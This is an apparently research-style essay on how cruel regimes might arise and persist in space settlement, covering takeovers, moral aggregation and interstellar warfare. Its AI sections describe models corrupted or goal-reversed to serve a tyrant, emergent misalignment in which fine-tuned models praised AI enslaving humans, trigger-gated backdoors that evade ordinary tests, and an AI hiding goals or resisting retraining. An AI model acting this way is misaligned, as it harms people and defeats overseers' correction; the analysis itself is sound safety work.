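People who emigrate to live by their own rules aren't always tolerant. The Puritans left England partly to worship as they wished, and their Massachusetts colony later hanged four Quakers. Jim Jones moved his church from California to a remote settlement in Guyana, where more than 900 people died in 1978 after he ordered a mass suicide. On a distant planet, followers of such a leader would have even less chance of escape.

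However, those who leave first may not arrive first. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light takes 1,000 years to reach a star ten light years away. A ship five times as fast that leaves 200 years later gets there 600 years before it. Leaving early therefore gives a lasting advantage only if ships are already about as fast as they will ever be, or if latecomers go elsewhere.

Governments might also forbid private expeditions, since any object that can cross interstellar space at high speed can also be used as a weapon. A sect would have to leave before such rules existed, get permission by hiding its intentions, or depart from somewhere with weak government.

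### Whether expansion favours the worst values

If many groups spread through space, the fastest to expand could end up with most of it. This is worrying if good values slow groups down. For instance, less thoughtful groups may take the nearest stars while others stop to think about the ethics of settlement.

Some of these races harm everyone in them. Two groups may both waste energy by rushing, although each would prefer to go slowly if the other did. They can both gain by agreeing on limits, but an agreement can't help if one group wants speed for its own sake.

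Kind people can often copy a ruthless competitor's strategy. For example, a group that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people can claim stars just as fast as a group that wants to fill it with paperclips, and decide what to build on them afterwards. As long as copying works, good aims don't put a group at a competitive disadvantage.

An actor with other aims cannot copy the strategy of an agent that wants only growth without giving up those aims. Such an agent might burn up a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, which anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse to do. How much this helps depends on how much speed the extra resources add. At half the speed of light, a journey of 100 light years takes 200 years, and a ship that is 1% faster arrives about two years earlier. If whoever arrives first can hold the system, a two-year lead would be enough to win it. If all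 ships travel close to the speed of light, which none can exceed, the extra resources may gain almost nothing.

Concern about suffering is a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two groups racing to reach other star systems use digital workers to build their ships, and the cheapest workers suffer. The indifferent group uses them immediately. The humane group first has to find out which designs suffer and then pay more for ones that don't. It can't postpone this until the race is over, because the workers would suffer during the race.

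This selection favours indifference much more than cruelty. A sadist who builds prisons spends resources that could have gone into ships, just as a humane group does when it builds comfortable homes. Sadism has no obvious competitive advantage over other aims, and an agent focused on growth would see a prison as waste. Competition is therefore more likely to produce suffering as a side effect than suffering inflicted on purpose.

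Competition might not eliminate cruel settlers. A group that spent 1% of its output on a prison would grow only slightly more slowly than one that spent nothing, and problems such as bad engineering or civil war could set either group back more. A retributive sect could spread widely if it also believed in having as many children and colonies as possible.

A central authority could forbid settlers who have locust-like or sadistic aims, but it would have to watch for them everywhere and stop them before they became strong. An authority with that much power could do enormous harm if a cruel person took it over. Reducing the danger from separate settlements could therefore increase the danger from a dominant power, and it isn't clear which is worse.

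### Taking over an existing settlement

A settlement with humane founders could still have a cruel government thousands of years later. Ambitious officers might stage a coup, or a new religion might spread among the population. Someone might corrupt the AI systems that run the settlement's police and industry. If a few machines control everything that keeps people alive, a usurper would only need to capture those machines.

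Even if takeovers are rare, some could be expected given enough settlements and enough time. If each of 1,000 settlements had a one in a million chance per year of being taken over by a fanatical retributivist, there would be one such takeover every thousand years on average, and about a thousand over a million years. This rate is invented, and the real rate would probably differ greatly from place to place, but it would have to be extremely low for such takeovers never to be expected.

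If governments changed often enough for fanatics to seize some of them, other people could probably overthrow the fanatics too. The worst case is a settlement where a coup is possible at first but change later becomes impossible, for instance because the new ruler gives its AI systems permanent orders. A founder could prevent this by making good institutions permanent from the beginning, but then nobody could correct any mistakes in them.

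Of the four routes, this one requires the least from the eventual tyrant and is the hardest to prevent from Earth. It also has the weakest evidence, because it depends on the politics of societies that nobody can describe. Humane societies have become cruel within a generation, but we can't tell from history how often that would happen among people with better technology, perhaps without ageing, and perhaps with minds quite different from ours.

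### An AI that obeys a cruel person

An AI could help a human take any of the four routes, or take one itself. An AI that obeys a sadist arises differently from one with cruel aims of its own, so the precautions against them differ.

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists what has to happen for a malevolent person to cause a catastrophe through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work. Humanity must first develop AGI. Somebody must also value punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake, and must then get an AGI to share those values.

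A sadistic or retributive person could run a laboratory that builds AGI. The laboratory might have been a serious competitor all along, or it might catch up by stealing information from the leading laboratory or buying it from a criminal who stole it. For the person to gain control, the laboratory's AGI would have to avoid being immediately overpowered by a rival system.

Alternatively, the person could gain control of the leading laboratory's AGI. They might be an important employee, or hold office in a political institution that can force the laboratory to obey. They could also attack the system from outside and irreversibly change its values.

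An AGI can reliably serve a sadist only if someone has worked out how to make AGI do what a person wants. Progress in AI safety on this problem reduces the risk of AI that nobody controls, but it also makes AI more useful to a tyrant. Good security and limits on who can give the AI orders would help guard against tyrants even if this problem were perfectly solved.

The list leaves out how likely each step is. It is easy to imagine a spy stealing an AI system, since the system is a file that can be copied. Taking control seems harder for an employee of a large company, where colleagues can inspect the work, but much easier if AI systems have replaced those colleagues. A head of government may not need to steal anything, which fits nonplus's view that most of the risk involves heads of government.

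### An AI with cruel aims of its own

Buhler also considers people with somewhat malevolent preferences that could not by themselves cause a long-term catastrophe. If such a person tried to shape an AGI, the result could be much worse than they intended. The AI might work out what the person would want after more thought and arrive at something crueller. Or an error in training might turn a mild wish for revenge into a general wish to hurt others.

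Someone might also reverse the goals of a well-meaning AI, perhaps out of spite towards its makers. If the AI wanted as many happy people as possible, the reversed version could want as many miserable people as possible. Reversal would have this effect only if the original AI cared about welfare and cared more when more individuals were involved. An AI designed to make paperclips, for example, would try to minimize the number of paperclips if its goals were reversed, which wouldn't require making anyone suffer.

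An AI might also acquire hostile preferences without any human malice. In some games, players do better if others expect them to take revenge even when it harms them, because others then avoid provoking them. If developers train AI systems by having them compete, training might reward a disposition to retaliate, and some systems might come to want retaliation for its own sake. Buhler calls such wishes conflict-seeking preferences and thinks people could pass them on to an AGI under basically the same conditions as the other harmful preferences.

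The Center on Long-Term Risk is particularly interested in spite. In a 2024 agenda for measurement research, Mia Taylor asks how AI systems might develop preferences that lead to conflict, and researchers could fairly easily adapt the agenda to study sadism. But spite can be useful, because an agent that never retaliates encourages others to exploit it. Developers may therefore want AI systems that punish cheating but don't enjoy the cheater's suffering.

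A useful experiment would let an AI system pay to reduce another player's winnings in a one-off game that nobody else can see, so that revenge has no value as a deterrent. If the system still paid across many different games, that would be some evidence of spite. To test for sadism, the experimenters would also have to vary whether the other player seemed to suffer, while keeping its losses the same.

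### Experiments on cruel language models

Language models have already produced cruel answers after training that had nothing to do with cruelty. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it about other topics, including what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi leaders.

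The apparent intention behind the code mattered. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become hostile. The researchers also trained a model that behaved badly only when a trigger appeared in the question, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. In an expanded version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

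Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for the cause of such traits inside two smaller open models. For each trait, they had a model answer the same questions when told to show the trait and when told to avoid it. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity, and adding more of it makes the model show the trait more strongly. One of the traits was "evil", which they defined as actively seeking to harm and manipulate people and make them suffer, out of malice and hatred.

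When training moved a model further along one of these directions, the model showed more of the corresponding trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The researchers could partly prevent this shift by adding the unwanted direction themselves during training, which left less for the model to learn.

These experiments show that a narrow fault in training can unintentionally change a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations, and that someone with access to a model's internal workings can easily make it act maliciously. They directly support the possibility that a cruel person could shape an AI, but offer much weaker support for the possibility that an AI will want suffering of its own accord.

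A cruel answer does not show that a language model has a lasting goal. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about murderers and evil robots, and can imitate any of these characters. The model trained on flawed code may have taken on the role of a villain because hiding security flaws from a user is something a villain would do. Even after this training, it gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. A lasting goal of enslaving humanity would usually appear more consistently, unless the model was hiding it.

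The change is also easy to undo in some cases. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model that had become hostile in this way. An AI that firmly wanted to cause suffering would presumably resist attempts to change that, which the models in these studies had no opportunity to do.

Buckels and her colleagues applied a better standard to human sadists in a different experiment from the one with the coffee grinder. Participants had to do a tedious task to get the chance to hurt someone with a blast of white noise. An AI system would give similar evidence of sadism if it repeatedly gave up other goals to make others suffer, kept doing so without an audience, and resisted attempts to train the behaviour away. An AI that played a villain for only a few hours could still do serious harm if it controlled weapons or a power grid.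 But to run a prison around a distant star for thousands of years, it would have to keep playing the part or actually want the prisoners to suffer.

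## How much harm a small share could do

Fanatical governments rule about 2% of the world's people today, and this small share limits the harm they can do. Althaus and his co-authors argue that a small share would probably be less reassuring in the far future, because fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. One percent of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is a billion star systems, and the accessible universe contains many galaxies.

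This claim is about the amount of suffering, so it could be true even if the future as a whole went very well. Whether the suffering would outweigh the good in the other 99% depends on other facts and on moral views.

### How many minds one star could power

The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3* (2015) sets the standard value for the Sun's power output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the power needs of a human brain as about 20 watts. If digital minds needed the same, a star like the Sun could power about 1.9 × 10²⁵ of them, or more than two million billion for every person alive today. A ruler who gave 1% of the star's output to a prison could hold 1.9 × 10²³ prisoners. Running the prisoners faster would not increase their total experience, because a mind that ran a million times faster would presumably use a million times as much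 power.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- Digital minds can suffer. If they can't, none of the other assumptions matters.
- A digital mind needs about as much power as a brain.
- The star is as bright as the Sun. Most stars are much dimmer, and many give off less than a hundredth of its light.
- Machines collect nearly all of the star's light.
- Every copy counts. If the ruler runs the same prisoner through the same day a billion times, it isn't obvious that this is a billion times as bad as doing it once.
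- The ruler wants that many victims.

The power a digital mind would need is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10%. The supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 21 million watts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. At that efficiency, a mind would need about 12,500 watts on Carlsmith's lower figure and 12.5 billion watts on the higher one. One star could then run 3 × 10²² minds at the lower wattage or 3 × 10¹⁶ at the higher. Even the smaller number of minds is almost four million times the present human population.

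Future computers will probably be more efficient than Frontier, but they may not be able to do much better than the brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times this minimum, while modern computers use about a billion times theirs. The paper offers this only as a rough reference. Colder computers would have a lower limit, and computers that never erased information could in principle avoid it, though they might be too slow to be useful.

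Carlsmith estimated how much computing it takes to do what a brain does, and none of these estimates covers how much it takes to feel pain. A machine might do everything a brain does without feeling anything. Or a much simpler program might be able to suffer, in which case a star could power far more victims than the estimates suggest.

Even if only biological creatures can suffer, a star provides enough energy to sustain a great many victims. In a forum discussion about space settlement, one commenter estimated that the sunlight from a star like the Sun could support 10²⁰ people by conventional farming, over ten billion times the present population. Each person would need about 2,800 square metres of sunlit farmland. To feed 1% of those people, the ruler would have to build farmland with more than five million times the Earth's surface area. A billion prisoners would need farmland about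 the size of Argentina, which seems much more feasible for a civilization that can travel between stars. A prison of that size would be one of the worst things that has ever happened, but the harm would not be astronomical in scale.

### How many victims a ruler would want

A ruler might need only a tiny share of a star's energy to punish everyone he wanted to. Suppose he wanted to torment digital copies of 100 billion people, roughly as many as have ever lived. If each copy used 20 watts, together they would need two trillion watts, which is about a tenth of the power humanity uses now and less than a hundred-trillionth of the star's output. He could use the rest for other purposes, including comfortable homes for his followers.

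This weakens the 1% claim. If a ruler has already imprisoned everyone he thinks guilty, a billion more star systems give him no one else to punish unless he creates them. Few retributivists would think it good to create wrongdoers in order to punish them. A sadist would not object to creating victims, but he may not want victims he will never see.

Fanatics could still have an astronomical number of victims if their own population grew. If they settled a billion systems with ten billion people in each, there would be 10¹⁹ of them. If their courts condemned one person in a thousand to endless torture, there would be 10¹⁶ prisoners, more than a million for every person alive today, without anyone creating victims on purpose. The claim is therefore more plausible for a large society that keeps finding new heretics than for a single tyrant with a fixed list of enemies.

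### When the suffering would outweigh the good

To compare the suffering with the good elsewhere, suppose that each ordinary system is good by an amount *g*, each hellish system is bad by an amount *b*, and hellish systems make up a share *s* of the total. The average value of a system is then (1 − *s*)*g* − *sb*. The whole is bad if this average is negative, which happens when *b*/*g* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*.

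| Share devoted to suffering | How many times as bad as an ordinary system is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| 0.01% | more than 9,999 |
| One in a million | more than 999,999 |

The relevant share is the share of resources that the rulers devote to causing suffering, which may be much smaller than the share they control. If fanatics hold 1% of a galaxy and spend 1% of their resources on prisons, the relevant share is 0.01%. To outweigh the good in the rest of the galaxy, the prisons would have to be about 10,000 times as bad, for the same resources, as ordinary life is good. This optimistically assumes that the rest of the fanatics' territory is as pleasant as anyone else's, but if it were worth nothing, the figure would fall only to 9,900.

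For a cruel 1% of star systems to cancel out the good in the rest, each would have to be 99 times as bad as an ordinary system is good. Differences in population alone could far exceed that ratio. If each ordinary system had one planet with ten billion happy people and left most of its starlight unused, a single system full of digital prisoners would hold about 19,000 times as many minds as 100 billion ordinary systems combined. If the other systems were also full of happy digital minds, each prisoner would have to suffer 99 times as much as each happy mind enjoyed life. The balance therefore depends as much on how the other 99% of systems use their energy as on what happens in the cruel ones.

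The comparison is closer if the prisons are smaller. If each hellish system held 100 billion prisoners and each ordinary system held 10 billion happy people, the suffering in the 1% would outweigh the happiness in the rest when a prisoner's life was about ten times as bad as a happy life is good. Many people would think endless torture is at least that bad.

The commenter who estimated how many people a star could feed also imagined a galaxy with 10,000 hellish systems, 10 million heavenly ones and 10 billion that are fairly normal but good, so about one system in a million is hellish. The commenter thought that, in terms of total welfare, this "would still be a pretty awesome future." Even without the heavenly systems, each hellish system would have to be more than a million times as bad as a normal one is good to outweigh the normal systems. Including the heavenly systems, 1,000 for every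 hellish one, raises that threshold further.

But if each hellish system spent only 1% of a Sun-like star's output on digital prisoners, the galaxy would contain about 2 × 10²⁷ of them. The 1% claim is about suffering on this scale, and it can be true even if the galaxy is good on balance. The example also isn't evidence that a real galaxy would turn out well, because the commenter simply chose the proportions. The commenter thought a future in space without some system of governance would quite likely be bad overall.

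More settlements make it more likely that at least one is cruel, and they increase the number of victims. But if each system has the same chance of becoming hellish, growth doesn't change the expected share of hellish systems, so it doesn't make the galaxy more likely to be bad on average.

### Whether pain is cheaper than happiness

If every system is full of digital minds, the balance depends on how much suffering and how much happiness a given amount of energy can produce. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman imagined computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called hedonium, and others designed to produce as much pain as possible, which he called dolorium. He expected the two to be equally efficient because pleasure and pain make similar demands on a mind, including connections to memory, decision-making and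 conscious reflection.

In humans, the worst pains may well be stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's explanation is that a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sexual act increases it. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and could make pleasures much more intense than any people now feel.

On this view, a galaxy with 1% dolorium would be good if it also had 2% hedonium, even if everything else in it were worth nothing. Shulman concluded that quite weak benevolence would be enough to make the future good. But most people would rather have families, art and work than fill a star system with machines that feel bliss. If nobody wants hedonium, a small amount of dolorium could outweigh these people's happiness.

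One commenter on Shulman's post objected that pain should be easier to produce than pleasure because a body can be broken in many more ways than it can be healthy. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage, and that artificial minds don't need this link. That seems right for a mind that engineers can set to feel anything. But happiness may still be harder to produce than agony if people want it to come from a world that really is going well, because someone would have to build that world, and agony doesn't require any particular surroundings.

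A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. Knutsson (2017) compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure or pain that someone can notice. But Knutsson points out that a machine designed to have as many of these differences as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly. Anyone who uses *b*/*g* faces the same problem, because they also have to assume that good and bad can be measured on one scale. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends that assumption by treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension. Even if that is correct, we still don't know how far the dimension extends in each direction.

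Knutsson also notes that the most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to create huge numbers of mildly contented minds, so pain could reach much greater extremes than pleasure even if Shulman were right about totals. And Shulman's comparison leaves out the effort needed to design the machines, which might be lower for pain.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without justifying it. On an Epicurean view, the best possible experience is the absence of all disturbance, so extreme pain has no positive counterpart. The reply adds that future competition might favour minds motivated by extreme suffering, as evolution apparently did. If so, even systems without a cruel ruler could be less good than the formula implies.

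Equal efficiency is a reasonable first guess about machines that nobody has built, but little evidence supports it. It also has limited relevance to a retributive ruler, who would have no use for dolorium. He wants particular people to suffer for what they did, so his prisoners need memories and personalities, which would take up much of their computing power. The realistic comparison is between a tortured person and a happy one, and in humans as they are now, the torture seems likely to be more extreme than the happiness.

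### How three moral views judge the galaxy

A classical utilitarian adds up happiness and suffering, giving equal weight to equal amounts, so the formula applies unchanged. The galaxy with 10,000 hellish systems is good overall unless each of them is about a million times as bad as a normal system is good. A classical utilitarian would still want to free the prisoners, but wouldn't give up the other ten billion systems to do it.

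Suffering-focused thinkers give suffering more weight, and their conclusions depend on how much more. If suffering counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of happiness, the break-even point for a 1% share falls from 99 to about one. In the commenter's galaxy it falls from a million to 10,000, so the galaxy could still be good. DiGiovanni explains that other suffering-focused views give extreme suffering absolute priority. On those views, no number of happy systems can make up for a single hell, and it would be better if nobody had settled the galaxy.

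DiGiovanni also mentions a common view that each additional miserable life is as bad as the last, while each additional happy life adds less value than the one before. On this view, whether the galaxy is good overall depends partly on its size. For example, if the value of happy systems grew with the square root of their number, ten billion of them would be worth 100,000 times as much as one. The galaxy would then be bad overall if each hellish system were just over ten times as bad as a single normal one is good.

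Someone who rejects adding up welfare across people would not use the formula at all. Nobody experiences the galaxy's total welfare, and a prisoner gains nothing from the happiness of strangers on other planets. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly argues that calling the whole satisfactory on balance overrides the judgement of victims who say nothing could compensate for their pain. But if nobody had settled the galaxy, the happy people would never have existed, so they could not miss their happiness.

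This is a strong reason not to tell the prisoners that their suffering is worthwhile. But if we refuse to add up harms, just as we refuse to add up benefits, one tortured prisoner gives us as much reason to condemn the galaxy as 10²⁷ would. We would also have to condemn almost any large society, including our own, since some people now alive are in pain that they would say nothing could make up for. A more moderate view would be that the number of victims matters, but other people's happiness doesn't cancel their suffering. On that view, the commenter's galaxy would be a catastrophe, and a galaxy with one hellish system would be a much smaller one.

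## Why distance makes an established regime hard to stop

The suffering a cruel regime causes depends on how long it lasts as well as how many people it controls. On Earth, outsiders have sometimes ended such regimes within a few years. The Khmer Rouge took Cambodia's capital in April 1975 and killed well over a million people before the Vietnamese army drove them out of the city in January 1979. They had less than four years because Vietnam only had to send its army across a border. A cruel ruler around another star would probably have much longer, because outsiders would have to travel so much farther to intervene.

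### How long help would take

Suppose a ruler starts torturing prisoners *d* light years from the nearest people who might help. News can't travel faster than light, so it takes at least *d* years to reach them. If they leave immediately, in ships that travel at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the journey takes another *d*/*v* years, so help arrives at least *d* + *d*/*v* years after the torture begins.

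The ruler might see the ships coming. If they travel *d* light-years at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, light from their departure reaches him after *d* years and the ships arrive after *d*/*v* years. He therefore has at most *d*/*v* − *d* years to prepare.

| Distance in light years | Speed of ships, as a fraction of light speed | Least delay before help arrives | Most warning the ruler can have |
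|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.1 | 46 years | 38 years |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2,100 years | 110 years |

The first row uses the distance from the Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. The other two rows show that faster ships shorten the delay only partly, because news of the regime cannot travel faster than light. Even at almost the speed of light, the delay is about 2*d*. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on deterrence between civilizations, similarly found that an attack on a target 200 light years away would rely on information at least 400 years old. Going from half to nine-tenths of light speed helps more with surprising the regime than with rescuing its victims quickly, because it shortens the delay by less than a third but the ruler's warning by almost nine-tenths.

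Real delays would be longer, since rescuers would need time to agree on a plan, build ships, accelerate and slow down. They might also never learn about the prison. From a distance, a computer running tortured minds would give off the same heat as one forecasting the weather, and the ruler would have no reason to tell anyone what it was running.

Even the shortest delay in the table could be extremely long for a digital prisoner. A prisoner whose mind ran a million times faster than a human brain would experience 46 million years of punishment before help arrived from 4.2 light years away.

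But *d* is the distance to the nearest power that could help, which may be much closer than Earth. If humane people lived around most stars, a prison 1,000 light years from Earth might have neighbours five light years away, and their ships could arrive within 15 years at half the speed of light. The delays would be long again if cruel rulers held a large, continuous territory. Korhonen models the galaxy as a disc with a radius of 50,000 light years. A round patch with 1% of the disc's area would have a radius of 5,000 light years, so a fleet at the edge, travelling at the same speed, would take at least 15,000 years to respond to news from the middle.

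A delay of a few decades could also give a new regime time to become strong. Suppose a settlement could carry out Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan for a Dyson swarm around its own star, and had a cruel ruler from the day work began. If ships left a system 4.2 light years away as soon as the news arrived there, and travelled at a tenth of light speed, they would reach the settlement 15 years after the swarm was finished. At half the speed of light, they would arrive less than 13 years after work began, when the settlement was still weak, and ships from as far as ten light years away could also arrive before the swarm was finished.

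### Galaxies beyond reach

If people settle other galaxies, some settlements could be so far away that help would never arrive. Space is expanding, and most cosmologists accept a model in which the expansion is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group, so they will stay within reach of each other. Galaxies outside the group are receding, and light that leaves here today will never reach the most distant ones.

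Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which he calls the affectable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article that puts the boundary in the same place, most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. About three more cross it every year. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts this slow loss at about one part in five billion a year.

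Ord points out that a traveller could go out and return only from within 8.25 billion light years, half the greatest distance that a traveller leaving now could reach. The same limit applies to rescue from a crime that is happening now, because the news has to travel here before rescuers can travel there.

For people here to stop a crime in a future settlement, the settlers must first travel out, news of the crime must come back, and help must then go out, so the distance is crossed three times. If settlers left today at nearly the speed of light and became cruel on arrival, people here could learn of it and reach them only within 5.5 billion light years, a third of the radius of the affectable universe. That region has one twenty-seventh of the affectable universe's volume, or about 4%. In the other 96%, any help would have to come from somewhere closer than the Milky Way.

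Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off every group of galaxies from all the others. After that, outsiders could never stop a regime that ruled a whole group, nor could it harm them.

These limits would change if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, and Ord acknowledges that this isn't settled. They also don't protect a ruler inside the Milky Way, since other powers in the galaxy could eventually reach him. Whether he could survive their arrival depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

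### Why a star system may be easier to hold than to take

Under defence dominance, holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it, so weak powers can hold out against strong ones. On Earth, defence dominance has never lasted, because somebody has always found a way to overcome defences such as castles or trenches. But a civilization at technological maturity would have no new ways left to discover. According to Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), whoever first got a star system might therefore be able to keep it indefinitely. The essay calls lasting defence dominance plausible but doesn't work out how a war between star systems would go.

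Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, tries to do so for a war between two equally advanced galaxies, the Milky Way and Andromeda, without any technology that breaks known physical laws. He considers three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers give no warning, because nothing can outrun light. But the people who fire them see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive.
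- Projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. But defenders have time to see them coming and need only push them slightly off course, since a projectile that misses will almost certainly fly on through empty space.
- Invasion ships can take territory, but they have to slow down first, perhaps for thousands of years and in full view. They then face an enemy with a whole galaxy's industry, while their own supplies are millions of years away.

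The need to slow down would seriously hamper rescuers even between neighbouring stars. A ship that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel for it, and the amount rises very steeply with speed. If the rocket's exhaust leaves the engine at 5% of the speed of light, the ship needs between six and seven kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives to stop from 10% of light speed, and about 59,000 kilograms to stop from 50%. Rescuers travelling fast could therefore bring very little with them. They could save fuel with a magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging on the thin gas between the stars, but Millidge argues that the drag would make the ship visible too.

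Pushing a projectile off course also takes much less energy than launching it. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous web page criticising *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, disputes that deflection is easy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 metres per second by burning its surface with lasers would take about 10²⁰ joules. That is about a millionth of the energy needed to accelerate the projectile to nine-tenths of light speed. Detecting the projectile early enough would be harder than deflecting it.

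Defenders can avoid lasers by moving. Millidge recommends spreading a civilization over billions of habitats that change course at random, which he thinks would make attacking it like "trying to punch holes in a fog." This would work even against the nearest neighbour, 4.2 light years away, who would have to predict where a habitat will be 8.4 years after the latest picture of it. If the habitat has changed its speed by just one metre per second, it will be more than 250,000 kilometres from the predicted position.

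These are good reasons to think conquest would be difficult. One participant in an online discussion about competition for space put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at perhaps 80%, arguing that whoever arrives first can defend a system with a small part of its resources. That figure is a personal guess, unsupported by any model.

However, the argument is much stronger for galaxies than for single stars. Millidge himself finds that defenders have only a small advantage between neighbouring systems, because at shorter distances attackers have more recent information and defenders get less warning. Similarly, in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says he thinks war looks unlikely at only some scales, and that good interstellar ships might make individual solar systems easy to reach. A ruler with one star system would therefore be among the least protected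 by distance.

Millidge also assumes that the two sides are equally strong, and the anonymous critic objects that this makes his conclusion circular. A cruel minority would be the weaker side. Rulers with 1% of a galaxy's resources could hold out against the other 99% only if attacking took more than 99 times the resources that defending did, and a ruler with one system facing 1,000 similar systems would need a ratio of more than 1,000 to one. A small defensive advantage is enough to make two equal powers leave each other alone, but it would not protect a regime that everyone else was willing to fight.

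In practice, the coalition could not use all its strength. Distant members would need thousands of years to send anything, and every member would have to keep some forces at home. But members could build up a fleet for centuries before launching it, and the ruler could not increase his star's energy output in response.

### Why attack may be easier than it looks

An attacker who only wants to destroy something doesn't have to slow down. At half the speed of light, one kilogram carries as much energy as about 3.3 megatons of TNT. By Korhonen's figures, a two-tonne object would carry roughly as much as all the nuclear weapons in the world, and a planet couldn't move out of its path.

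The attacker has to supply that energy, but anyone who controls a star has plenty. If no energy were lost, one second of the Sun's output could accelerate 27 million tonnes to half the speed of light. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of that output could send a small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy we can reach. Deflecting one projectile may take few resources, but an attacker who can launch millions might need only one to get through.

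Defenders might also miss the launch, which could leave them with much less warning than the formula allows. By Korhonen's rough calculation, a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe approaching Earth at 12% of light speed when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun, 12 to 24 hours before impact. Advanced defenders would have far better telescopes, spread over a much larger region, but attackers could make their projectiles small, cold and dark.

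Lasers are also more dangerous at short range, because their beams spread with distance. Focusing infrared light on a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away would take a mirror, or a group of mirrors working together, about 100 million kilometres wide, rather than the thousands of kilometres Millidge suggests. From 4.2 light years away, 160 kilometres would be enough for the same size of spot. A ruler's neighbours could therefore threaten anything of his that stays on a predictable path, including the panels that collect his star's light.

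A ruler who feared attack could move his people and prisoners into scattered habitats powered by nuclear fusion. This would be safer but less efficient, and a prison that had to keep moving and hiding might hold far fewer victims than one that used the star's full output. So the threat of attack could reduce the harm even if nobody carried it out.

Weapons that copy themselves would remove much of the attacker's supply problem. A probe of a few kilograms might land on an unwatched asteroid, build more probes from the rock, and eventually produce an army inside the ruler's own system. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers what would happen if the owners of such machines went to war. They would drop any limits on numbers and use all the material they could get, perhaps 10²² to 10²³ kilograms in a typical system, a range that includes the Moon's mass.

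A probe would need time and unguarded material to copy itself. Millidge includes such an "infection" in his plan for the attacker, but he expects a well-prepared defender to notice any unexplained use of matter or energy. A ruler who feared escapes and revolts would probably watch his territory closely anyway. Self-copying weapons therefore seem most useful against a new settlement with empty regions, or a territory too large for its rulers to watch everywhere.

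People who think attack has the advantage often conclude that everyone would have to strike first. In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern claims that mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation deters each side from attacking, would not work in space, and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Korhonen argues the opposite. To escape punishment, an attacker has to identify every important target, hit all of them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid being attacked by others who see what happened. If each of these four has a 95% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is about 19%. At 90% each, it is 34%.

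These percentages are illustrative, and Korhonen leaves out attackers with ideological motives, who might accept such risks. Still, by this reasoning, a cruel ruler could deter a rescue even if he couldn't win a war. He would only need to persuade his neighbours that some of his weapons would survive their attack and might destroy one of their planets.

### Containing, destroying and liberating

Much depends on whether outsiders want to contain a regime, destroy it or free its prisoners. Containing it means preventing it from gaining more territory. Destroying it means wrecking its machines and habitats, regardless of who is inside. Freeing the prisoners means taking control of the prison while they are still alive.

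Containment is easiest if defence has the advantage, because the regime then can't take surrounding stars that other powers already hold. Its neighbours would only have to defend themselves and claim any empty systems before the regime did. But the regime's own territory would be equally safe from attack, so its prisoners would remain there.

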